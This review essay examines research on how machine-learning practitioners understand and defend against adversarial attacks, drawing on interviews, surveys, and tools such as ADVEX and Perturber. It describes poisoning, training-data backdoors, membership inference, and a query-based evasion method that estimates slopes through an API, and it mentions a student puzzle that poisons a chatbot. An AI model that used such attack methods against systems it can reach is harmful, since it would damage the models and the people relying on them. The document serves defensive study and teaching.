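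Drawing helps show what participants mean by an attack, because each arrow has to start and end at a specific point. If the data scientist at the lender says she worries about poisoning, she could mean several things. An arrow from the brokers' records into the training step would show that she understands the attack. An arrow from a stolen database password would show that she is thinking of an ordinary break-in. One participant connected the word "backdoor" to the Python modules his company used. He took it in its usual security sense of malicious code hidden in software, but the interviewers meant a backdoor planted through the training data.

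The first main finding was confusion between machine-learning security and ordinary security. One participant began reasoning about evasion but ended up talking about "which keys we use". Another thought that a poisoner would have to break into Google's cloud infrastructure, although the attack would arrive in data that users upload. This confusion can lead to the wrong defence. Passwords and encryption keep strangers out, but an evasion attacker may be a customer with a valid account.

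Practitioners are sometimes right to mention access control. If only employees can query a model, keeping outsiders off the network prevents most evasion. Bieringer and colleagues also found that participants didn't treat ordinary security and machine-learning security as the same thing. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned ordinary defences and clearly regarded them as such. Eight mentioned measures that make attacks on a model harder, such as retraining or having a person check the data, but they had often introduced them for other reasons.

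The second finding was that practitioners think about whole workflows, while most research papers examine a single model. Eleven participants presented their project as a sequence of steps, six described several models or pipelines, and five included the larger system around them. A library trainer that wraps one model is less useful for such projects because it doesn't show a developer which of three connected models to defend, or whether a manipulated input that fools the first would still do harm after the third.

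The participants knew machine learning well. They averaged 6.6 correct answers on an eight-question quiz, compared with about 2.7 expected from guessing. The interviews show that capable people make these mistakes, but fifteen interviews, more than half of them with managers, are far too few to estimate how many do.

### Attacks met and attackers' access

The same group surveyed a larger sample of 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), recruited mainly through direct messages and online communities. Before naming any attack, the researchers asked about the "most pressing security challenges" in the respondents' AI work. Respondents mentioned problems with data, such as leaks, 52 times, ordinary security 35 times and adversarial machine learning 21 times. Those 21 included seven mentions of poisoning, three of evasion and one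 of model extraction.

Grosse and colleagues write that they had asked explicitly about adversarial machine learning, but their question doesn't mention it, so someone who answered "user access control" had not misunderstood the question. The answers show what people think of first, but they can't show that people were unaware of what they left out.

The researchers then asked respondents whether their AI systems had been circumvented. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe the most severe case.

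| Most severe case | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attack, such as hijacked computing power | 4 |
| No usable description | 9 |

Two of the three evasion cases involved image recognition in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One of the poisoning cases was clearly deliberate. Employees of a partner company who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

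The 17.3% figure therefore overstates the rate of attacks on machine learning. The five described cases, 3.6% of respondents, may understate it, because some vague answers could refer to real attacks, respondents described only their worst incident, and people can't report attacks they didn't notice.

Grosse and colleagues then described individual attacks in two sentences each, without naming them, and asked how relevant they were and why. They included an invented threat, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Some respondents rated even this threat highly relevant, although it scored significantly lower than the real attacks. Respondents did distinguish it from the real attacks, then, but in a survey of this kind some people will express worry about almost anything that sounds dangerous. The reasons they gave also revealed misunderstandings that the ratings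 alone would have hidden. In five replies, respondents dismissed evasion by referring to the training data, which an evasion attack does not change, and in six they treated evasion as an ordinary fault in the model rather than a security problem.

The survey also asked respondents to select the kinds of security measures their organisation had from a list that included documentation, guidelines, incident response and security testing. Organisations tended to have more kinds if they had used machine learning for longer, had experienced a circumvention or expected an attack. Respondents who reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning also selected more kinds. Organisation size made no detectable difference.

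Having defences in place may lead people to learn about attacks, rather than the other way round, so teaching people about attacks might not lead to more defences. Someone whose job includes security testing will learn about attacks, and a company that monitors its systems will notice more incidents. The count of defences is also a crude measure, because a written guideline adds as much to it as a technical defence, and nobody checked whether either worked.

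Many respondents who dismissed an attack gave a sensible reason. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, examined how often outsiders have such access. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners each chose one project and reported what third parties could access. The training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases and open in 6.6%. Outsiders could query the model in 39.5%. They had the access that evasion requires in 34.6%, but had the access needed for an attack that also uses the model's internal parameters in only 4.1%. These percentages are of all respondents, many of whom skipped some questions, so the shares among those who answered would be higher.

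Whether an evasion attack can succeed also depends on how many queries the model's owner permits. Of the eleven published evasion attacks in the comparison that need a finite number of queries, eight needed between 100 and 1,000. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, which would stop such an attack, and another 16% set no limit. The lender, whose partners send applications to the model all day, is much more exposed than a company with an internal forecasting tool.

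Low concern is therefore partly justified and doesn't always reflect ignorance. But respondents could only report the routes they knew of, and some attacks arrive indirectly. Almost half (48.1%) took models from third parties and trained them further, and such models can already contain backdoors. Knowledge of AI security was also not associated with tighter access in this sample, so companies with closed models probably had other reasons for closing them.

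### How wording and recruitment change the figures

Practitioners in all the studies thought of ordinary security first, and Siva Kumar et al. and Grosse et al. both found more concern about poisoning than about evasion. The figures for how many people know about attacks seem to conflict badly.

| Study | Who answered | What counted as knowledge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | Working knowledge of adversarial machine learning | 18% |
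| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners | Familiar with at least one of four attacks, with explanations supplied | 76% |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 14 practitioners | Able to write down the mathematics of at least one attack | 7% |
| Grosse and colleagues (2022) | 139 practitioners | Self-reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning | 29% |

Most of this spread probably comes from the studies' different standards for "familiar". Bieringer and colleagues reserved the word for people who could state an attack formally, but most of their participants had at least heard of the common attacks. Boenisch and colleagues let respondents decide what it meant. A reader who sees only the percentages could conclude that awareness is either widespread or almost absent.

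Defining an attack before asking about it also changes the answers. Without a definition, a survey partly measures vocabulary, because some people know the idea but not the term. But a definition can make an unfamiliar attack seem familiar and create concern that wasn't there before. In the 2022 survey, respondents mentioned poisoning seven times unprompted. After reading a description, 69 gave reasons why it was relevant to them. Part of the gap arises because a threat can be relevant without being among the most pressing, but the description surely accounts for some of it. In the interviews, five of the 15 participants didn't mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers raised them. Both studies asked an open question first and defined the attacks afterwards, which at least separates unprompted answers from prompted ones.

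Self-selection probably makes practitioners look more aware than they are. Only about 6% of those who opened the questionnaire by Boenisch and colleagues completed it, and the researchers acknowledged that these people might be unusually interested in security. Nine people declined the 2022 survey because they knew too little, had never met the topic or considered it irrelevant, so the views of some of the least aware practitioners are missing from the results. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly from the ART community. Their figure for attacks encountered may be too low, however, because up to 35 of the 139 respondents were academics without industry experience.

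Some participants in the drawing study also misjudged their own knowledge. One who had reported high knowledge of adversarial machine learning seemed to think that poisoning affected only neural networks, although it can affect other kinds of model too. Another had reported no knowledge of adversarial machine learning, or of security in general, but described model extraction well: somebody "could send us 100.000 images and collect all the results" and then build a model from them.

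Reports of having implemented a defence are even weaker evidence. The developer whose perturbation bound was 255 times too small would in good faith report using adversarial training, and a survey would count her among the few practitioners who protect their models.

The figures are also getting old. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still cites the 24% from 2020 as evidence that awareness is low. A newer user study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), compares people in industry with people in academia. The surveys from 2020 to 2023 don't include prompt injection in their lists of attacks, and Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT from the 2023 survey. The results therefore describe people who train or maintain their own models, and can't be applied to the many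 developers who now build applications on someone else's language model.

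## Interviews on why defences are not put in place

Some practitioners in these surveys knew about attacks but had no defence. To find out why, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about how they learn, how they test their models and what would keep them from protecting those models. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it.

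### How the interviews worked

Mink and colleagues advertised the interview as a paid job on Upwork, a freelancing platform, offering $89 for 90 minutes. The advertisement didn't mention security or privacy, so it was less likely than the earlier surveys to put off people who felt they knew too little about these topics. Applicants needed at least a year's experience with predictive models in a company, but two of the 23 who passed the screening turned out not to have it. The remaining 21 lived in 14 countries, and only three described themselves as freelancers or self-employed.

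The interviews averaged 80 minutes. In the first two parts, the interviewers asked about the participant's education and current project and avoided mentioning security, to see whether anyone would raise it. They then asked about ordinary security, and only at the end about attacks on models. Participants had to explain adversarial machine learning in their own words before they heard a definition. Some said they knew the term, which would have counted as knowledge in a tick-box survey, but then described generative adversarial networks, a similarly named technique for producing realistic artificial data.

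The researchers coded nearly 28 hours of recordings, which means they attached short labels to passages of the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. A remark such as "There's no person as such, responsible for the security" might be labelled "responsibility undefined". Three of the researchers did the coding in two rounds. In the first, they based the labels on topics from the interview guide. Two people labelled each transcript independently and then met to settle their differences, which came from overlooked remarks rather than conflicting interpretations. In the second round, they developed new labels from what participants had said and revised them until the labels stopped changing.

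Many interview studies also report an inter-rater statistic, which measures how well the coders agree. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of passages on which two coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 passages. If each applied the label to 50 passages, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.8, which is high. If each applied it to only 10, chance agreement is 82% and κ falls to 0.44.

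Mink and colleagues deliberately left out a measure of agreement between coders. They wanted to discover which obstacles exist, not how common they are, and they feared that coders aiming for agreement would simplify what participants said to fit the labels. This is fair, because an obstacle that one participant describes in detail exists however a second coder would have labelled it. But the paper mostly reports that "several" participants said something, so readers cannot use it to work out which obstacle is the most common.

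The interviews stopped at saturation, when further interviews bring up no new themes. In software engineering, 21 is an ordinary sample size. *How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found an average of about 17 participants across 427 papers. Of the 14 papers it examined closely, only four discussed saturation explicitly. It also cites research in which about nine interviews were enough to identify the topics, but 16 to 24 were needed to understand them.

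Saturation doesn't guarantee a complete list of obstacles. If an obstacle affects one practitioner in ten, a random sample of 21 has about an 11% chance (0.9²¹) of including no one who faces it. If it affects one in twenty, the chance is 34%. The sample also wasn't random, and it included hardly anyone who had tried to defend a model, so more interviews with similar people would not have revealed what goes wrong when someone tries.

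### Why participants hadn't learned about attacks

Participants mostly learned what their work demanded, because far more new material on machine learning is published than anyone can read. Many of the demands came from clients and managers, who participants doubted had heard of attacks on models. The exception was a data scientist who built models for defence intelligence, where dealing with opponents is a normal part of the job. Even there, clients often didn't ask for protection, and the team had to convince its data suppliers that the threat was real.

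Employers required security training, but it covered passwords, phishing and access to files. One engineer had taken further courses to "convince the big clients" that the company took data privacy seriously. Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning that clients could have insisted on.

Only three participants had studied the subject at university, and two of them said their courses consisted largely of reading research papers. All three could name a threat to real systems, but none could describe a defence concretely. Nobody had come across the subject in an online course, although many had learned machine learning that way. People forget lectures, so these recollections are better evidence of what practitioners retain than of what universities teach.

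Participants who tried to learn from research papers found them difficult. One had to read a paper three or four times to understand it, and an engineer at a transcription service said that reproducing published results "is never straightforward". Blogs and podcasts were easier to follow, but participants found them by chance, and the content covered attacks more than remedies. Colleagues often recommended courses and explained difficult papers, but they were no help with machine-learning security, and only the defence data scientist worked with specialists in it.

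Several participants also assumed that security was unrelated to machine learning. A data scientist in the car industry said that the data must not leak but saw no problem specific to models, which overlooks membership inference. After the interviewers explained attacks of this kind, some participants wanted to learn more, while others still thought security was outside their field.

### Why they couldn't judge the risk

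All the participants who built models measured the models' performance, usually by accuracy or a similar score on held-out data, but only one had tested a model for attacks before release. Some teams ran similar tests without intending them as security checks. The data scientist in the car industry would invite colleagues to give a new model any input they liked and promise a treat to whoever broke it. Others tried negative numbers, huge numbers or complicated sentences.

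Their instinct was sound, but they had no systematic way to search for inputs that make the model fail. If a credit model has 28 features and each can take ten plausible values, there are 10²⁸ possible applications, and colleagues trying inputs by hand might test a hundred. An attack program uses the model's scores to guide its search, so it may find a failure within seconds even after an afternoon of manual testing has found none.

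None of the participants monitored their models for attacks, though some had checks that might have caught one by accident. One engineer's team compared its current data with data from a month earlier, and a speech researcher relied on clients to report errors. Mink and colleagues point out that such checks could reveal poisoning that badly damages a model, but only after the harm had begun, and would probably miss subtle evasion. For example, if a lender receives 30,000 applications a month and a fraudster submits 20 of them, each overstating income by 20,000 dollars, the average income rises by about 13 dollars, which is too little for a comparison of monthly averages to detect.

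### Two misconceptions

Two participants had thought about attacks and concluded that their companies were reasonably safe. Both reasoned sensibly from a wrong premise.

One interviewee was an engineer at a company that built models for clients and made them available through an API. The engineer agreed that altered inputs that fool a model were worrying, but said "it can only happen on the backend of our company". In the engineer's view, an attacker would have to break in deeply enough to change the company's data, and could then do worse things.

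An evasion attacker doesn't need to break in. Suppose that the API returns a score that changes smoothly with the input. The attacker sends an input x and records the score f(x). Next, they change one feature by a small amount h and send it again. The slope for that feature is approximately

[f(x + h in feature i) − f(x)] / h

If the model has 28 features, an attacker can estimate how the score responds to each one with 29 queries. The attacker then changes the features they control in the direction that helps most, and repeats this from the new input. Other attacks work on an extracted copy of the model, and some need only the final decision, although they usually take more queries. In every case the attacker uses the API as any customer would.

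Mink and colleagues conclude that the company's system was vulnerable without the engineer knowing it. They didn't attack the system, and the engineer hadn't disclosed what the models were for, so a cap on queries or a manual check might have stopped a real attacker. The mistake still matters, because an engineer who believes that the danger lies in the backend will secure the backend and never test what a customer can do through the API.

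The other participant, a data scientist and manager in banking, had seven years' experience. Their models used sensitive financial data to predict property prices and credit scores, among other things. Clients could submit inputs and receive predictions. The manager was worried about data breaches but felt the bank was "covered" because an attacker would first have to get past the security team.

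A security team can keep strangers out, but a firewall would not stop a dishonest client from attempting membership inference. The client could log in with valid credentials, submit someone's details as an ordinary request, and check how confident the model is, all without copying a file.

Mink and colleagues somewhat overstate the risk when they say that an untrustworthy client can extract data from such a model unless the bank uses purpose-built techniques, such as training with differential privacy. Some models leak very little, and ordinary measures such as query limits, rounded scores and contracts with clients reduce the risk. But someone has to choose those measures with this attack in mind. The manager had never worked on a project with the security team and described the two groups as living in "two different sets of worlds", so it is doubtful that the security team knew what the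 models might leak.

Misconceptions of this kind also arose during the interviews. The interviewers defined the attacks and gave examples, but several participants still misunderstood what an attacker needs or which defences work until they had discussed it in detail. Readers of a library's documentation can't have that discussion, and an introductory page gives them roughly a definition and two examples.

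### Why nobody took on the work

Attacks often cross the boundaries between teams. Someone can plant a backdoor while a company is collecting data, but its effects appear only when the model is in use. The people best placed to stop it are those who prepare the data or train the model. In many of the participants' companies, different people handled these stages and rarely talked to each other. Data scientists didn't know how their data had been gathered or checked, and a data engineer didn't know what models the data was for. One data scientist received data from clients and simply trained on it.

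Nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the model. Different participants assigned the job to a security programmer, the web developers, the IT department and the owner of the company. Only one knew of a team dedicated to it. Some people acted on their own initiative, including a software engineer who removed private information from a dataset because it seemed the right thing to do. Others said they followed the company's rules, which didn't mention attacks on models.

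Defences also competed with other work for time and money. An engineer in logistics said that short projects left neither time nor energy for security. The defence data scientist thought that a company would need three or four experts, costing millions of dollars a year in total. Interviewees also disagreed about losing accuracy. The logistics engineer expected customers to accept a loss if the project would otherwise collapse, but an analyst argued that a bank loses money with every error and that "the security guys" should adapt rather than the modellers. Giving defences a low priority may have been reasonable for some of these businesses.

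The interviewers also asked participants how they would implement a defence. Many said they would look for a ready-made tool, such as a Python package or a function in the cloud service they already used, but none of them knew of one. Two such Python packages, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and CleverHans, had been available for years by the time the paper came out in 2023.

### Obstacles that participants could only imagine

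Because nobody interviewed had used a ready-made tool, nobody described choosing a perturbation bound, misreading an error message or testing a defended model with an attack that was too weak. The interviews therefore help to explain why practitioners don't use defence libraries, but they can't show what goes wrong when people do use one, or whether a better library would help them.

Even the obstacles to implementation were partly hypothetical, because many participants had only just learned what the attacks were when the interviewers asked what would prevent them from defending a model. They knew their deadlines and budgets well, so their answers about time and money deserve some trust. Their views on accuracy are less reliable, since almost none of them had seen how much a defence reduces it. In the password experiments, too, people were poor judges of what they would do in a situation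 they hadn't faced.

The interviews also included almost nobody with defences in place to compare with the other participants. To show that isolated teams or short deadlines prevent defences, researchers would need to find that companies with defences have fewer isolated teams or longer deadlines, which may not be the case. The defence data scientist's account suggests a different explanation, since that team saw attacks "all the time" and took precautions without waiting for clients to ask. Grosse and colleagues similarly found more security measures in organisations that had experienced a circumvention or expected an attack. Experience of attacks may affect whether defences are put in place more than any of the obstacles participants named, though one interview and a correlation can't establish this.

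### Advocates and courses

Mink and colleagues recommend that companies encourage security "champions", enthusiasts within a machine-learning team who promote good practice and keep in touch with the security department. They also recommend that companies hire an expert if they can afford one, and that every company decide who is responsible for attacks on models. These suggestions fit the problems of isolation and unassigned responsibility well, but the supporting evidence comes from ordinary software development. Mink and colleagues also acknowledge that an enthusiast may not know how to implement a defence.

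Champions also need support from their employers. *Four Approaches to Security Champions Programs*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, describes a company that restarted its programme and still couldn't keep its volunteers. Another company, which succeeded, chose people for their interest instead of their job title, trained them, and tracked results such as the number of vulnerabilities found. Four companies, which surely differed in other ways too, are too few to show which of these measures mattered. There seems to be no published trial of champions in machine-learning teams.

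Another recommendation is to teach the subject in required courses, starting with undergraduates, and to cover defences as well as attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* reports a small test of this idea, a survey of 12 professionals. Concern about attacks was significantly associated with education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security, but not with education (p = 0.101) or work experience (p = 0.056) in machine learning. These differences are slight, and a sample of 12 is too small to show that the two backgrounds have different effects.

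The same researchers gave 15 students two capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, with 15 minutes for each. The harder one was a poisoning attack, in which students had to feed misleading text to a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a cookie. Afterwards, more of them thought that machine learning and security were connected. But the researchers had recruited "security or CTF enthusiasts" and had no comparison group. The students also didn't practise applying defences, which was missing from the university courses that the interviewees remembered too.

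Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024 about privacy risks in general-purpose AI systems such as language models. Most had heard of the main protective techniques, and several called differential privacy the "gold standard", but they reported little use of anything beyond a few methods such as anonymisation. They said it was difficult to measure privacy and to find an acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness.

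These developers were unusually well educated (13 had doctorates) and had received the interview questions in advance, so they may have looked more knowledgeable than their colleagues would have. Low use even in this group suggests that use is also low among other developers. The study concerns privacy, so applying its findings directly to adversarial training would be a stretch. Still, it suggests that if courses removed the first obstacle Mink and colleagues describe, many practitioners would run into the later ones.

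### Assessment tools and built-in defences

Mink and colleagues also ask for tools that let non-experts assess and monitor their models. They favour light monitoring as a first step because it needn't reduce accuracy and could show managers whether anyone is attacking. *Privy* (2025) tested a similar idea with a tool that helps practitioners who aren't privacy experts identify and reduce privacy risks in planned AI products. Practitioners reported that the tool made them more aware of privacy issues and prompted them to look for further resources. They also expected their organisations to resist privacy work that seemed to conflict with a product team's goals, and a risk-assessment tool can't remove that resistance.

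*AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists a lack of clear, practical advice on defences among developers' problems. It proposes a public collection of resources with a short "Start here" section for people who build with AI but aren't security experts. This would help the participants who didn't know that any tools existed, if they looked for advice.

Building defences into popular libraries and platforms would reach developers who never look for them. Participants liked this idea best, and one thought that a mention in TensorFlow would also spread awareness. The closest thing to a test of the idea involves a different kind of protection, a file format called safetensors. Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models, introduced it in September 2022. Several older formats let an attacker hide a program that runs when someone loads the model. Safetensors files store only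 numbers and descriptions of them, so they have no place for a hidden program. Hugging Face also provided a converter that creates a safe copy of a model and sends it to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept with a click.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 model repositories that were older than the format and still active in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% came from the converter. Hardly any owners of older models switched without it, which is good evidence for making protection easy to adopt.

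In a much larger set of the converter's pull requests, however, 83.5% were still open and owners had accepted only 13.9%. Many owners may never have noticed the requests, because anyone can request a conversion of any public model. Owners who discussed the conversion wanted to check that the converted model still worked, and some reported files that failed to load or models that performed worse. Of the repositories that had adopted the format, 98.7% also kept their old files, so a user who loads those files has no more protection than before.

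Adversarial training would be harder to build into a platform than file-format conversion. A conversion has one correct result, which the platform can check by comparing the new model with the old one, and the owner doesn't have to decide anything. With adversarial training, the user would have to choose a perturbation bound or accept a default. A defence built into TensorFlow would reach many practitioners like those in the interviews, but they could still make the same mistakes with units as users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

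## Hands-on studies of tools for adversarial attacks and defences

A search of the published literature found no experiment in which practitioners had to defend a model with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) or a similar library and researchers then checked the result. One may exist in a student thesis or company report, which a search could easily miss. Researchers have run experiments of this kind with differential-privacy libraries. Nicolae and colleagues designed ART so that users could easily combine several defences, such as adversarial training, input preprocessing and runtime detection of manipulated inputs. Nobody seems to know how many developers can apply even one of these defences correctly.

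Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, narrowed about 100,000 search results to 380 papers and described the machine-learning practitioner as a "conspicuous absent" from this literature. To their knowledge, nobody had studied the obstacles practitioners meet when they try to make models robust. This claim was slightly too strong, since Siva Kumar and colleagues had already interviewed organisations about securing their models, and the review's search terms didn't include "usability" or "developer". But it still seems true of hands-on tests.

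The studies closest to this question concern tools and exercises that teach people about attacks or let them explore a model's weaknesses. They could have measured whether participants understood an attack, whether they liked the tool, and whether they could correctly defend a model. Success on one of these measures doesn't imply success on another. For example, someone could answer every quiz question about evasion correctly and still apply a bound of 8/255, which is meant for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, to pixels that run from 0 to 255.

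### A course exercise that comes close

*AI assisted Malware Analysis* (Gupta, Mittal and Abdelsalam, 2020) outlines a university course that includes almost exactly the missing task. Students build machine-learning malware detectors, use the CleverHans library to create adversarial examples that evade their own detectors, and then apply adversarial training. The outline reports no student results. Students would need to take an introductory cybersecurity course first, so they would know more about security than most practitioners do.

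The exercise describes adversarial training as retraining a model on adversarial examples "so that the model will not be fooled by such examples". A student could follow this description exactly and still have a detector that is easily fooled. Suppose she creates 1,000 examples that fool her detector, adds them to the training data with the correct labels, retrains the detector and tests it on the same 1,000. It will probably classify most of them correctly. But an attacker would run the attack again on the retrained detector and get new examples that she never tested. Mądry and colleagues' method addresses this by running the attack afresh on every batch during training.

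A lecturer who ran this exercise could collect the missing data with fairly little effort by attacking each student's final model again and recording how many withstood the attack.

### ADVEX, a visual tool for learners

*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) presents ADVEX, an interactive web page for people who know machine learning but not adversarial attacks. The learner uses a slider to set the size of the change to the images, then presses a button to attack two image classifiers side by side. Bar charts show each model's accuracy before and after the attack. A scatterplot shows each image as a dot. The left half of the dot is coloured by the true class and the right half by the model's prediction, so wrong predictions appear as two-coloured dots.

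You and colleagues tested ADVEX with 12 people from a local university. All had completed at least one machine-learning project, and all rated their experience with adversarial machine learning at 1 or 2 out of 7. They began with a nine-question quiz, in which five questions were about attacks and four checked their basic knowledge of machine learning. After a short tutorial they had up to 30 minutes to explore one attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel once, by the full bound r, in whichever direction increases the model's loss:

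x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and only its sign matters. Participants spent an average of about 16 minutes with the tool, then took a second quiz that repeated the nine questions and added ten new ones about attacks.

The researchers excluded two people who got fewer than half of the basic questions right. Among the other ten, the average score on questions about attacks rose from 50% to 93%. With all 12 included, it rose from 52% to 90%.

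Ten people are enough to show that scores went up. The average gain of 43.3 percentage points and the published test statistic (t = 6.48) imply a standard error of about 6.7 points, so the plausible range for the average gain is roughly 28 to 58 points. More participants would narrow this range, but they wouldn't show what caused the gain. Participants had seen five of the questions about attacks beforehand, knew a second quiz was coming, and could win an extra $10 for a high score. They also did well on the ten new questions, so they hadn't merely looked up answers to the old ones, although the new questions may have been easier.

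A comparison group would have helped far more than a larger sample. You et al. left one out because they thought existing visual tools were too limited for a fair comparison, and because they meant ADVEX to supplement ordinary teaching. But ADVEX also contains a tutorial and explanatory text, and a second group could have read only the text for the same length of time. Without that group, it's impossible to tell whether the moving dots added anything.

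Participants gave ADVEX median ratings of 6 out of 7 for enjoyment, engagement and willingness to recommend it. The lowest engagement rating, a 4, came from a participant who said that, as a programmer, "I should be able to get more involved and write custom code directly". Practitioners using a real library can make mistakes when they write such code. Participants in this study could not confuse one pixel scale with another, because the researchers had already normalised the images and fixed the slider's four positions, from 0 to 0.03. Participants also did not train any models.

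Teachers had recommended FGSM to the researchers because it is simple, which makes it a sensible first lesson. But it is a poor test of a defence, because a network can resist this one-step attack and still fail when the attack is repeated over several steps. A learner who knows only FGSM and uses it to test a defended model could easily conclude that a useless defence works.

You and colleagues also gave ADVEX to seven experts, who explored two attacks on four models, one of them adversarially trained. All seven praised the tool and thought it easy to pick up. The researchers had interviewed two of them while designing it, so those two were partly judging their own suggestions. The experts' opinions are also predictions about how easy other people would find the tool, and such predictions can be wrong, as Mindermann and colleagues' was about which cryptography library students would find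 easier.

### Perturber, a tool tried by researchers

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes Perturber, a web application for finding weaknesses in image classifiers. It displays a 3D scene containing an object such as a dog or a racing car. The user can turn the object, blur the background, remove the texture or run an adversarial attack one step at a time. The predictions of two models, such as an ordinary one and an adversarially trained one, change on the screen as the user moves the controls.

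Five machine-learning researchers tried the tool. Four did so in video calls of about an hour, thinking aloud while two of its developers watched and helped them find functions. The fifth worked alone and sent a written report. The participants had no set task, but the developers asked them to say what they intended before each action and what they expected the model to do.

Three of the five were surprised at how easily zooming or rotating the object disrupted the adversarially trained model, and two noticed that it was sensitive to the background. Sietzen and colleagues checked these observations with measurements on a different network. On photographs with deliberately misleading backgrounds, the ordinary model classified 22.3% correctly and the adversarially trained one 12.3%, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. The adversarially trained model's predictions also fluctuated more when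 the object was rotated, for three of the four objects tested.

Adversarial training defends against small changes to pixels, but in this case the defended model performed worse on another kind of change. A practitioner who tested it only with attacks inside the perturbation bound would not discover this.

Two of the five participants had helped to design Perturber, and a third joined the project afterwards. All three are authors of the paper. A co-designer knows where the controls are and wants the tool to succeed, so praise from the group is very weak evidence that Perturber is easy to use. The participants' ties to the project hardly matter for the finding about the weakness to backgrounds, because anyone can repeat that measurement.

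One participant thought Perturber could give non-experts a feeling for how easily such models fail. That may well be true, but no non-experts took part. The participants were researchers who specialised in interpreting models or making them robust, and the study did not test what they had learned.

### Two security puzzles

The 15 students in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* began with a capture-the-flag puzzle that involved no attack. They had to type sentences into a bakery's text classifier, which retrained after each one, until its confidence was above 80% on all six test sentences. Twelve succeeded.

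Nobody solved the second puzzle, the poisoning attack on the bakery's chatbot, yet 53% of the students thought the 15 minutes were enough. So the study can't show that the puzzles taught anyone to carry out a poisoning attack, let alone prevent one.

The questions students answered both before and after the puzzles were about their attitudes. Interest in machine learning stayed the same. Agreement that such puzzles are a good way to learn security fell slightly, while agreement that they are a good way to learn other subjects, such as machine learning, rose. Belief that machine learning and security are connected also grew, but this is hard to interpret because someone who has just spent half an hour on machine-learning puzzles in a security study can guess which answer the researchers hope for. A control group that solved ordinary security puzzles and answered the same questions would have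 shown how much of the change came from such guesses.

The survey of 12 professionals in the same paper involved no tool, and its main statistical result is wrong. The values cited earlier as p-values, 0.017 for work experience in security and 0.035 for education in security, are only the probabilities of the exact tables of answers observed, as the formulas in the paper's appendix show. A p-value must also include the probabilities of all other tables that are no more likely than the observed one.

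The p-value for education can be calculated by counting. Seven of the 12 professionals had studied security, and there are 792 ways to choose seven people from 12. Of these, 28 produce the observed table, a probability of 28/792, or 0.035. Adding the tables that are equally or less likely brings the total to 57, so p = 57/792, or about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold. For work experience, the same correction gives a p-value of about 0.80. The answers on education also don't differ in the direction the paper suggests. One of the seven people who had studied security called it "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five who hadn't.

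### Which outcomes the studies measured

Only the ADVEX study tested understanding with a quiz, and none of the studies measured whether anyone could defend a model.

| Study | Participants | Understanding an attack | Liking the tool or exercise | Correctly defending a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | No results reported | Not measured | Not measured | Task set, no results |
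| You and colleagues, learners | 12 | Quiz before and after | Ratings and interviews | Not measured |
| You and colleagues, experts | 7 | Not measured | Interviews | Not measured |
| Sietzen and colleagues | 5 | Remarks while exploring | Remarks | Not measured |
| *Comparative Insights*, students | 15 | One attack puzzle, which nobody solved | Ratings of difficulty and attitudes | Not measured |

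### The experiment still to be done

The missing experiment would give practitioners an image classifier, its training data with pixel values from 0 to 255, and a robustness library. Their written task would be to make the model withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels in any pixel while losing no more than ten percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. Participants would choose the defence, set its parameters, train the model and test it themselves. A credit model would be closer to many people's work, but experts would first have to agree on which changes to a credit application the model should withstand.

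Computing time is a practical difficulty and may be one reason nobody has done this. Adversarial training is slow, so a participant may wait hours for a result and have little chance to notice and correct a mistake. A very small network would train faster but may be unable to learn the task under a strong attack, so researchers would have to check in advance that a correct solution works on the model they supply. They should also provide a fixed, working version of the library, because a participant who runs into a problem with its programming interface could lose the whole session to it. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) reports that maintenance records involving programming interfaces took longest to resolve, 54 days on average.

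One experiment could test both an added check in ART and a short lesson on evasion. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would use ART as released. The others would use the same version with a check that compares the perturbation bound with the range of the data and reports the largest change the attack made. Half of each group, also chosen at random, would first have the lesson, perhaps with ADVEX, and the rest would have an equally long lesson on another part of machine learning. If the check raised the success rate from 30% to 60%, about 100 people would be enough to detect the effect. The same 100 would be enough to test the lesson, if its effect doesn't depend much on which version of the library people use.

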